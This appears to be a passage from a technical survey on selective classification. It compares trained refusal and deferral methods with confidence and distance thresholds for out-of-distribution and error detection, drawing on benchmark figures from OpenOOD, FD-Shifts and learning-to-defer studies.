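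Other methods make their own outliers. *BootOOD* generates them from the features of familiar images. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) inserts artificial objects into street scenes, and its detector then finds real road obstacles it has never seen. This probably works because the detector's builder knows where unfamiliar objects will appear and what will surround them.

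Training on varied outliers doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the familiar data was 100 ImageNet classes and the outliers came from 800 others. Outlier exposure still accepted 69.2% of novel images from other collections. The paper's new method reduced that to 63.6%, but it also reduced AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%.

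### Which route fits which data

When only familiar data is available, SIRC is the safer choice, because a useless second score barely changes its decisions. The black-box plug-in can do better, but it relies on its novelty score behaving like a density ratio, which a builder should first check on some novel examples. SIRC's first score only has to be bounded and higher for right answers, so learned confidence could replace the softmax score, though Xia and Bouganis didn't test this.

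If a large, varied collection of outliers is available, an abstain class is the simplest method to train, and the score to use is the highest probability among the ordinary classes. The outliers must be cropped, resized and compressed in the same way as the familiar data. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that such collections don't exist for every field. Small training sets also cause problems. With about 10,000 images, Shah couldn't get outlier exposure to train stably from scratch and had to start from an already trained classifier with a low learning rate.

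A log of real inputs suits POSCOD or the loss-based plug-in if novel inputs are common enough in it to estimate their share. Labelling the whole log "abstain" would be a mistake, because much of it is familiar. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) studies how a network can separate the novel inputs from the familiar ones itself. The builder should also repeat the estimate as new inputs arrive, because a ratio learned from last year's novel inputs may not fit this year's.

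Whichever outliers the builder uses, they should test on whole kinds that were left out of training. If the outliers include animals, vehicles and buildings, the builder can train three times, each time omitting a different kind and testing on it. This estimates how well the classifier detects unfamiliar kinds of outliers more accurately than holding out a random tenth of the images.

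## How trained refusal compares with thresholds in benchmarks

In 2018, the inventors of learned confidence ran the tests that favoured it, using only CIFAR-10 and house numbers as familiar data. Other researchers have since trained networks with hints on more kinds of data and compared c with the softmax score and many newer scores. Learned confidence kept a small lead on CIFAR-10, but the softmax score of an ordinary network did better on most other data.

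### Detecting new classes

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods on shared sets of familiar and novel images. All the novel images belong to new classes, and the benchmark divides them into a near group and a far group. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed images from the novel sets if they showed a familiar class, including 1,203 from TinyImageNet, and left out the badly resized image sets that were common in earlier tests.

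The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for the softmax score of an ordinary network and for the learned confidence of a network trained with hints.

| Familiar data | Classes | Near, softmax | Near, hints | Far, softmax | Far, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 83.3 | 79.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
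| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 85.2 | 83.9 |

On CIFAR-10, hints gain about 2 points in both groups. Three training runs of the same method typically differed by less than half a point, so the gain is probably real. On CIFAR-100, hints lose almost 9 points in both groups. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, they lose 4 to 5 points on near images and make little difference on far ones. The classifiers' accuracies were within 0.7 points of each other on every benchmark, so the loss comes mainly from the score.

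The ImageNet-1K row is the weakest evidence, because it has only one run per method. For training methods without a published ImageNet network, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network for 30 passes over the data. If they did this for hints, the network had to learn c when its classifier already fitted the training images. "Far" also means something different for ImageNet. With 1,000 varied classes, it is hard to say which other images are similar, so Zhang and colleagues labelled each set near or far by how well existing detectors handled it.

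### Testing for novelty or for failure

Jaeger and colleagues object to this whole kind of test. Researchers who work on novelty detection usually say they want to keep a classifier's mistakes from going unnoticed, but they measure how well a score separates two collections of images. Such a test rewards a score for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. It usually leaves out covariate shift, which may cause many mistakes in practice. It also ignores any harm that the special training does to the classifier.

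The ten made-up images for the digit reader show how much the choice of test matters. Here is the AUROC of the same ten softmax scores under four rules:

| Rule | Images that should score high | Images that should score low | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes against all familiar images | 6 familiar | l, B, K | 0.61 |
| The same, with the typed 9 counted as familiar | 6 familiar, typed 9 | l, B, K | 0.57 |
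| New classes against correctly read familiar images | 5 familiar | l, B, K | 0.67 |
| Wrong answers against right ones | 5 familiar, typed 9 | l, B, K, blurred 3 | 0.71 |

OpenOOD's main test follows the first rule. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that follows the second, called full-spectrum detection. It adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the familiar images, because a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Every current method performs much worse on this version.

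Jaeger and colleagues prefer the last rule in general and use the third for new classes. Switching from the first rule to the third can by itself change how the methods rank. They trained networks on some of the animal species in a collection of camera-trap photographs and used the remaining species as new classes. The refusal output of Deep Gamblers ranked first of 12 scores under the first rule and eighth under the third.

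Their argument is convincing if refusals exist only to prevent wrong answers. But a builder may also want to find a broken sensor or a new species, and then a novel input matters even if the classifier answers correctly. Failure tests also have a drawback, because AURC depends on the mix of images. When they tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, only about a quarter of the images were familiar and correctly classified, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.41. Hints scored 0.420 and softmax 0.429, which look nearly equal, but the gap to the best possible value is about 40% smaller for hints.

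### Detecting mistakes

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that includes CIFAR, house numbers (SVHN), the camera-trap photographs (iWildCam), tissue images that may show a tumour (CAMELYON), and photographs of objects in 13 broad categories (BREEDS). They trained most networks five times, the tissue networks ten times because their results varied widely, and the BREEDS networks only twice.

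The table covers mistakes on familiar test images. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. AUROC here measures how well each method's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Each cell gives the softmax result first, then the hints result.

| Familiar data | AURC | Accuracy, % | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 / 5.22 | 94.3 / 94.7 | 93.7 / 93.7 |
| SVHN | 4.85 / 7.27 | 96.1 / 96.0 | 92.9 / 87.4 |
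| BREEDS | 8.19 / 9.71 | 92.7 / 93.0 | 93.8 / 91.0 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 / 33.8 | 94.0 / 89.7 | 89.2 / 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 / 91.3 | 75.1 / 72.6 | 87.4 / 84.2 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 76.0 | 89.1 / 81.9 |

Training with hints gives better results only on CIFAR-10. The last two columns suggest that this improvement comes from a slightly better classifier, since c ranks the answers no better than softmax does. On the tissue images, the hint-trained network makes more mistakes and ranks its answers less well. On SVHN and iWildCam, its accuracy is almost unchanged, so its worse results come from the ranking.

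Hints also did worse than softmax under covariate shift. On tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data, the AURC was 282 with hints and 143 with softmax. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it was 97.5 with hints and 93.0 with softmax.

Deep Gamblers had more mixed results. Its refusal output beat the ordinary softmax score on familiar CIFAR-10 and tissue images but did worse on the other four datasets. Deep Gamblers training sometimes improved the softmax score, however. Jaeger and colleagues averaged softmax probabilities over 50 runs with dropout, for networks with and without this training. The Deep Gamblers networks had the lower AURC on four of the six familiar test sets, with 4.30 against 6.93 on tissue and much smaller gains on BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But on tissue from the new hospital, their AURC was 273, against 151 for ordinary training, so a builder who had tested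 only on the original hospitals would have chosen the worse network for the new one.

A test of failure detection has to include the classifier's accuracy, as ConfidNet's results on CIFAR-100 show. ConfidNet ranked its answers better than dropout averaging did, with an AUROC of 88.9% against 87.5%. But dropout averaging raised the classifier's accuracy to 75.5%, compared with 73.3% for the network that ConfidNet assessed. Dropout averaging therefore had the better (lower) AURC, 67.0 against 72.7. ConfidNet's AUROC looks better partly because its classifier made more mistakes to detect.

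### Energy and feature distance

Scores that a builder can compute from an ordinary network without retraining it are another alternative to trained refusals. Some, such as energy and the largest logit, use the logits. The two images in the first example of logits have the same softmax score but energy scores of 6.0 and −4.0.

Other scores measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how widely the features spread in each direction. A relative version subtracts the distance to the average of all the training images, so features that are unusual for every class count for less. Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to individual training images. ViM, described earlier, combines energy with the residual.

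The table gives the OpenOOD results, with near and far AUROC in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
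| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |

None of these scores is much better than softmax on near images, and on ImageNet-1K the plain Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance on them. Energy and ViM improve detection of far images, by 4 and 7 points on ImageNet-1K. Learned confidence beats energy only on CIFAR-10. On the other benchmarks, computing energy from an ordinary network's logits works better than training the network to output a confidence score.

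Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every benchmark. On near images, the nearest-neighbour score reached 90.6% for CIFAR-10 but only 71.1% for ImageNet-1K. ASH, which deletes or rescales some internal features before computing a score, did worse on CIFAR-10 (75.3%) but better on ImageNet-1K (78.2%). Training on outliers gave the largest gain on near images. Outlier exposure reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 88.3% on CIFAR-100, using outliers from classes that don't appear in the test.

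A score that detects novel data well can still be bad at spotting mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer they had adapted to CIFAR-100, and measured its AURC, where lower is better. With CIFAR-10 images as the novel data, the Mahalanobis score had an AURC of 219, compared with 238 for softmax. For ordinary mistakes on familiar images, the Mahalanobis score had 21.4 and softmax had 14.2. When they trained on broad categories with some classes left out of each, and tested on the missing classes, the Mahalanobis score had 158 and softmax had 70.

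### Which score leads as images become less familiar

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide the most direct comparison because they rank 22 scores on each network, including those trained with hints. They used VGG-13 convolutional networks trained with hints, with Deep Gamblers, or with the ordinary loss and an added ConfidNet output. They also tested a vision transformer, but with only one kind of fine-tuning and without hints. The familiar data was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, or TinyImageNet.

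They sorted the novel sets into near, mid and far by measuring how far each set's images lay from the familiar ones in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. In each case, they then looked for the leading group of scores, meaning those that their statistical test couldn't tell apart from the best one.

| Test | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on familiar images | Softmax, generalized entropy, learned refusal outputs | Softmax, generalized entropy |
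| Near novelty | Energy, largest logit, often NNGuide | Different leaders for each familiar dataset |
| Mid novelty | Energy, CTM, fDBD | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far novelty | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

Generalized entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the top classes. CTM compares the direction of an image's features with the direction of each class's weights. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, relative to their distance from the average training features. NNGuide multiplies energy by the image's similarity to training images the network classifies confidently. Kernel reconstruction error is a nonlinear version of the residual. pNML measures how easily the last layer could be refitted to give the image any label.

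The learned outputs regularly ranked first only at detecting mistakes on familiar images, even on the networks trained with hints. The energy or feature scores of such a network are therefore a better choice than c for detecting novel images, even if c works well for catching mistakes.

Several features of the study limit this conclusion. Most of the networks come from FD-Shifts, so the study doesn't independently confirm that benchmark. For the CIFAR networks, the mid group includes the shrunken LSUN images with the resizing fault. A score's absence from the leading group is also weak evidence against it, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't correct for the large number of individual comparisons, and a correction could only add scores to the leading groups. The distance labels also differ from those in OpenOOD, which counts house numbers as far from CIFAR-10 rather than mid.

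### When distance beats confidence

The 2026 revision of the same paper describes an attempt to predict which family of scores will suit a given network, starting from neural collapse. In neural collapse, the features of each class contract towards their average during long training, and the weights for that class line up with that average. When collapse is strong, the features of an image from a known class point almost exactly along one set of weights, so CTM can recognise the image by direction alone.

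Energy depends on the length of the features as well as their direction. Suppose a familiar image's features point straight along the weights for its class and produce a logit of 10. A novel image has features twice as long, but their cosine to those weights is only 0.6. Its logit is 2 × 0.6 × 10 = 12, so it looks more familiar than the familiar image when judged by the largest logit. CTM scores the novel image 0.6 and the familiar one 1. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that such unusually long features explain why CTM and fDBD replace energy on far images, but they call this explanation exploratory. CTM and fDBD didn't replace energy on their transformers, which had collapsed much less, perhaps because they kept features from their earlier training.

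They then trained a simple model on the VGG-13 networks to predict a shortlist of good scores, using eight measurements of collapse and no novel images. They tested it on another convolutional network, ResNet-18, by measuring how far the best score on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. The shortfall was 55% smaller than with CTM on near images, 75% smaller on mid images and 80% smaller on far images.

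That comparison favors the method, because a shortlist held about eight scores and CTM is only one. A random shortlist of the same length is a fairer baseline, and the reductions against it were 36%, 36% and 65%. The builder still has to choose one score from the list. On 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were no better than random ones.

On ImageNet, a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales all feature vectors to the same length was the best of the 22 scores in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the plain version. But how the network was trained matters here too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a 2026 study by Krumpl and colleagues, who applied 21 detectors to 56 ImageNet networks that shared an architecture but were trained differently, and found that no detector was best for all of them.

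### Why the 2018 gains did not carry over

An error in reimplementing the method is an unlikely explanation. Jaeger and colleagues repeated the 2018 set-up with a different learning-rate schedule. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the novel data, they got an AUROC of 96.5%, compared with 97.0% in the original paper. Their schedule did better than the original one in the other settings they checked.

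The choice of novel images explains at most part of the change. The badly resized sets may have inflated the 2018 figures, but OpenOOD leaves them out and still finds a gain of 2 points on CIFAR-10. FD-Shifts offers a cleaner comparison because it tests two VGG-13 networks on the same novel images of house numbers. Learned confidence scores 97.8% to softmax's 95.8% with the CIFAR-10 network, but only 74.8% to softmax's 88.4% with the CIFAR-100 network. Because the novel images are the same, the reversal must come from the familiar data and what the network learned from it.

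Having many classes may make hints less effective, but they can also fail with very few. In OpenOOD, hints win with 10 classes and lose on near images with 100 or more, though the loss is larger with 100 classes than with 1,000. In FD-Shifts, learned confidence is much worse on the tissue task, which has only two classes. It also did worse when Jaeger and colleagues trained on six of the ten digits in SVHN and used the other four as novel data, reaching 88.0% compared with 93.9% for softmax.

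Tuning the nudge can't explain the whole 2018 gain, because learned confidence also beat softmax without it. Later researchers may also have tuned hints too little. Jaeger and colleagues tried seven payoffs for Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, but for hints they mention choosing only whether to use dropout. A larger hint budget might have helped on difficult data. This is conjecture, and the refusal output of Deep Gamblers still did poorly on CIFAR-100 despite the extra tuning, with an AURC of 89.8.

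The remaining possible explanation is that the classifier made too few mistakes during training. DeVries and Taylor altered the training images to try to prevent this, but Jaeger and colleagues did so for only three of their six datasets. The table shows which datasets had altered images and how much the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers dropped when learned confidence replaced softmax confidence.

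| Familiar data | Altered training images | Drop in AUROC, points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, flips, masking | 0 |
| BREEDS | Flips, colour changes | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rotation, flips, masking | 3.2 |
| SVHN | None | 5.5 |
| CAMELYON | None | 5.5 |
| iWildCam | None | 7.2 |

The drop is larger on every dataset without altered images than on any dataset with them. CIFAR-100 also fits the explanation, though less directly. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class, so a network can memorise the training images and still get a quarter of new images wrong.

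Six datasets are few, though, and they differ in network and length of training. The tissue networks saw each image only five times, so they had little opportunity to memorise 300,000 of them. The same shortage of mistakes should hurt ConfidNet, which did very badly on iWildCam but matched softmax on SVHN and beat it on tissue. None of the benchmarks reports the error rate on training images, which would help settle the matter. A shortage of mistakes is the explanation that best fits the figures, but it remains a conjecture until somebody trains the same network with and without altered images and measures the training errors and the quality of c.

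### A test for a proposed refusal method

A reviewer can ask the builder of a trained refusal to do the following.

1. State what refusals are for. If they should prevent wrong answers, use AURC on a mix of inputs like the expected one. If they should find new kinds of input, report how many the detector catches at a number of false alarms that the staff can handle.
2. Train an ordinary network as a control, with the same architecture, altered images, number of passes and choice of dropout. Train each version at least three times.
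3. Compute the softmax score, the energy score and one feature-distance score on both networks, using 64-bit numbers for softmax. Comparisons within one network test the score, and comparisons between the two networks test the training.
4. Report results separately for familiar inputs, covariate shift, near new classes and far new classes, including noise. For near classes, leave some of the builder's own classes out of training. Remove novel images that show a known class, and prepare all images in the same way.
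5. Give every method a similar number of tuning attempts. If tuning uses novel inputs, take them from classes that don't appear in the test.
6. Show accuracy and AUROC next to AURC, with the spread between training runs.
7. Record the error rate on the training images as the network saw them, and the range of c on those images. If the network makes almost no mistakes, alter the images more strongly and train again before judging the method.
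8. Set the cut-off on held-out familiar inputs, then measure the error rate under covariate shift. Jaeger and colleagues did this with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, using Geifman and El-Yaniv's search and a target error rate of 15%. The limit held on familiar images and failed as the corruption became stronger.

Trained refusal should replace the threshold only if it beats the ordinary network's best simple score by more than the spread between runs, on the kinds of input the system will receive.

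## Passing the refused inputs to someone who can answer

A refused input still needs an answer. During hint training, the network gets help from the true label, which is always right. In use, help comes from an expert, either a person or a larger model, who can be wrong and costs money to consult. The learned confidence c doesn't account for the expert's accuracy or cost. A low c suggests that the right answer would help, but a digit too blurred for the network may also be too blurred for the expert.

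### When asking is worth the price

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, charge 1 for a wrong answer, whether it comes from the classifier or the expert, and allow an extra fee for each question. The cheapest policy is then:

defer when (expert's chance of being right) − (cost of asking) > p_max

Both chances are for the particular input. The table applies the rule with a fee of 0.15.

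| Classifier right | Expert right | Expected cost of answering | Expected cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | answer |
| 60% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | ask |
| 52% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 | answer |
| 80% | 99% | 0.20 | 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 | ask |

In the first two rows, the expert is equally good on both inputs, so the rule reduces to Chow's, with a refusal cost of 0.25 and a cut-off of 0.75. The refusal cost has to include the expert's error rate as well as the fee. A builder who counted only the fee would set the cut-off at 0.85 and ask the expert about the 80% prediction, losing 0.05 on average each time.

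In the last two rows, the expert's skill varies, and the classifier keeps the input it is less sure of. No cut-off on the softmax score can produce that pair of decisions. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a cut-off on the first model's confidence is enough in some cases, such as when the second model is always right, but can fail in others, such as under distribution shift.

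### Training the classifier and the deferral together

Mozannar and Sontag add one output to the network, for "defer". It resembles the abstain class of earlier methods, but it learns from the expert's record. Write q for the softmax probabilities over all the outputs, eleven in the case of the digit reader. The loss for one image is

loss = −log q_right − [expert was right] · log q_defer

The bracket is 1 if the expert's recorded answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Take a group of images that look alike, where class i has probability p_i and the expert is right with probability a. The loss is lowest at

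q_i = p_i / (1 + a) and q_defer = a / (1 + a)

With p_max = 0.6 and a = 0.9, the top class gets 0.32 and "defer" gets 0.47, so the system defers. Dividing everything by 1 + a doesn't change which output is largest.

This loss does not include a fee for deferring. A more general version in the same paper weights each output by how far its penalty falls below the largest penalty for that image. With a fee of 0.15 and an expert who was right, the correct class has a weight of 1 and "defer" has 0.85. If the expert was wrong, the weights are 1.15 for the correct class, 0.15 for each wrong class and 0 for "defer". These weights reproduce the rule above exactly.

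Training requires examples with the image, the true label and the expert's answer, which are expensive to collect. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to train with fewer of them. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crowdworkers' answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and drew from those answers to simulate an average worker as the expert. This expert was right 95.2% of the time overall, but only 91.0% of the time on cats. They trained a small model to predict the expert's mistakes on half of these images, then used it to fill in the missing records for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

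| Method | Accuracy of the whole system | Share the classifier answers | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral loss with filled-in records | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Separate confidence estimates for classifier and expert | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The deferral loss produced the more accurate system, about one point better than asking the expert every time. But that system asked the expert about 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the system with separate estimates, and the experiment had no penalty for asking. At these settings, the system with separate estimates has the lower total penalty once the penalty for a question exceeds about 4% of the penalty for a mistake.

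Joint training helps most when the classifier is weak or has little data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes, the system reached 70.1%, against 62.3% with separate estimates. A builder can also give less weight to images that the expert gets right, so that a small model uses its capacity on the others. The resulting classifier may do poorly on the inputs it normally passes to the expert, so the fallback for when the expert is unavailable should be an ordinary classifier.

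*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss has another fault when there are several experts. Each expert gets a "defer" output and a term in the loss. When an expert is right about an image, that expert's term pushes down all the other outputs, including the one for the correct class. With three identical experts who are each right 90% of the time, the top class's output in the example falls from 0.32 to 0.6 / 3.7, or 0.16. The best decision is the same, but the network is harder to train and its outputs are harder to read as probabilities.

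To fix this, they keep an ordinary softmax for the classes and give each expert a separate output between 0 and 1, trained to predict whether that expert is right. On pictures of clothing, this did better than the 2020 loss in all 36 matched comparisons. It also produces the two numbers in the deferral rule directly, so the builder doesn't have to retrain the model when the fee changes.

### Deferral on novel inputs

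The rule compares the expert's estimated chance of being right with the estimated probability of the most likely class, and on a novel input both estimates are extrapolations. The training loss constrains the "defer" output for the letter K no more than it constrains c. Kang and colleagues observed, with other losses, that novelty pushes the outputs towards the best constant answer. If that also happens here and the expert is right 95% of the time, a classifier with ten equally common classes will compare 0.95 with 0.10 and ask for help. A scan classifier trained on data with 99% healthy patients will compare 0.95 with 0.99 and answer "healthy".

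In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared trained deferral with uncertainty thresholds on about 101,000 retinal photographs, 3% of which showed glaucoma. Their two trained methods apply a fixed penalty to each deferral and don't use an expert's answers, so the comparison tests how well the methods decide when to defer, but not whether they account for which images the expert reads well.

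On familiar images, both trained methods deferred the right cases at low deferral rates, but one got worse above about 15% and the other above about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly glaucoma images, whether or not it classified them correctly. Small changes in the penalty for deferring also caused large jumps in the deferral rate. With a plain softmax threshold, accuracy rose as intended when more images went to the expert.

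When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, that same trained method consistently deferred images it had classified correctly. Only two of the threshold methods still worked as expected, and the softmax threshold was not one of them. The better of the two, SWAG, draws ten versions of the network's weights from a distribution fitted during training and measures how much their outputs vary. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, every model classified so badly that Wundram and Baumgartner saw no point in testing deferral. These results cover only one dataset and two trained methods, but they don't support the hope that trained deferral copes better with shift than thresholds do.

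A separate check for novelty can override the error estimates. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, warns that an error estimate fitted on familiar data can be too low on a new river. Its system measures the Mahalanobis distance from each case to the training features. If the distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the training data, the system sets the classifier's estimated risk of error to at least 1/2. If the reviewer is always right, the system then defers whenever a review costs less than half as much as an error. The check can't help with shifts that don't change the features, such as a change in which label is right for the same measurements.

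The gate also adjusts only the estimate of the classifier's accuracy, not the expert's. If the expert is right about 60% of the time on the new river, a fee of 0.15 leaves 0.45, which is worse than using a classifier that is right half the time. A builder therefore needs some record of the expert's accuracy on inputs that the gate flags. For new classes, the classifier has no chance of being right, so asking is worthwhile whenever the expert's chance of being right exceeds the fee. But the expert must be able to reply "none of these", because a clerk who has to label a letter K as one of the ten digits will also be wrong.

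### Experts who tire, leave or return

An expert's skill can also change during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. If the expert's accuracy in the first example above fell from 90% to 72%, the expert's value after the fee would fall from 0.75 to 0.57, so the classifier should keep its 60% prediction.

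Mou and colleagues make the "defer" output depend on time in two ways. One version has a separate "defer" output for each step of the expert's session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and receives a signal showing whether the expert was right when last consulted. This signal exists only for deferred inputs, because the expert isn't asked about the others.

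The main test used simulated experts whose accuracy changed over sessions of 50 images, following the curves of three CIFAR-10H annotators. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in percent.

| Deferral method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate output per step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
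| Recurrent, no feedback about the expert | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Removing all feedback reduces the gain by at most 0.4 points, so most of the gain comes from learning the expert's usual schedule. Feedback matters more when the expert departs from that schedule, though even during a sudden 15-point drop it added only about 0.6 points for the first annotator. Mou and colleagues also replayed 200 real answers from each annotator. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

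With a simulated radiologist who tires over the week, the system's average AUROC on chest X-rays rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. The researchers had amplified the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a real department should expect a smaller gain. In a test on abusive tweets with three invented patterns of drift, the recurrent version gained between 0.9 and 1.3 points. In all the simulations, the expert's accuracy depended on the time and not on the difficulty of the case, although a tired reader may fail mainly on hard cases.

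A system that has stopped asking also can't find out that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest asking occasionally to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a method for a pool of experts whose availability changes. In each round the system sees an input and the available experts, then either predicts a class itself or picks an expert to answer. It learns only whether the chosen answer was right and what it cost. With a small probability it picks at random among all the classes and available experts, so that it keeps collecting information about each.

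Dang and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule of the same linear form, chosen with hindsight. Under their assumptions about the loss, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the limit on average regret per round falls tenfold when T grows a thousandfold. Under a further condition on the scores, total regret grows no faster than the square root of T. They report experiments with both fixed and drifting experts.

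To keep costs between 0 and 1, the method divides the expert's cost by 1 plus the fee but leaves the classifier's cost alone. With a fee of 0.15, an expert who is right 90% of the time is then worth 0.9 / 1.15, or 0.78, instead of 0.75, so the system will ask about a prediction that is 77% likely to be right, which it should answer itself. The random choice is a larger obstacle for some uses, such as in hospitals, where even an occasional random label is unacceptable, though a tweet filter could tolerate one.

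### Learners that may not guess

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that must never guess. In each round, the learner receives an input and either answers or replies "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also have a limit, even if an opponent picks the inputs.

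"Knows What It Knows" gives the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the first is present without the second, and the owner has to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With 10 patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised outcomes might have to say "I don't know" about each one. But only 10 × 9 = 90 pairs of patrons could be the two responsible. The owner can keep a list of the pairs that fit every evening so far, predict when they all agree, and otherwise say "I don't know" and see what happens. Each time, the outcome rules out at least one pair, so the owner will say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

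This learner can answer about a group it has never seen if all the remaining explanations give the same answer. It doesn't consider how far an input is from earlier ones. In another of the paper's examples, the cost of a route is a weighted sum of three features. After learning that a route with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1, the learner can work out that (0, 1, 1) costs 2, but it has to ask about (0, 0, 1).

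However, a learner that must be certain before it answers can need to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when certain features, out of 40 possible ones, are all present. A learner that is allowed to guess can find the rule with at most 41 mistakes, while one that isn't could need on the order of a million questions. The framework also assumes that the true rule is on the learner's list. If it isn't, all the remaining rules can give the same wrong answer.

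### What asking a mentor can guarantee

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow mistakes that are unlikely to be disastrous. In each round the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action to take. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the chances for the actions taken is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's probability minus the learner's. The learner never observes the chances, since in practice one sees only whether a disaster happened.

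They first prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the learner can't learn anything about one section by asking about another.

Suppose a learner has a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. Its questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, and in the rest it has to guess between two actions. In the paper's construction, with the steepness constant set to 1, each wrong action adds an average disaster risk of 1 in 40,000. If the learner guesses wrong in half of 900,000 rounds, the expected number of disasters is about 11, and its chance of avoiding them all is roughly 0.001%.

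The positive result needs further assumptions:

- **Transfer between similar inputs.** Using the action that the mentor chose for one input on another input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L.
- **A simple, fixed mentor.** The mentor's policy never changes and belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn. Formally, the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in small regions. Both dimensions measure how many patterns of answers the set can produce.
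- **A safe mentor who always replies.** The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, so a careless mentor makes it worthless.
- **A measure of distance.** The learner can tell exactly how far a new input is from the ones it has asked about.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies whose actions differed from the mentor's. In the other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights and checks the proposed action before taking it. For example, if the policy proposes discharging a patient, the algorithm finds the most similar earlier patient whom the mentor discharged. If even that patient is too different from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor.

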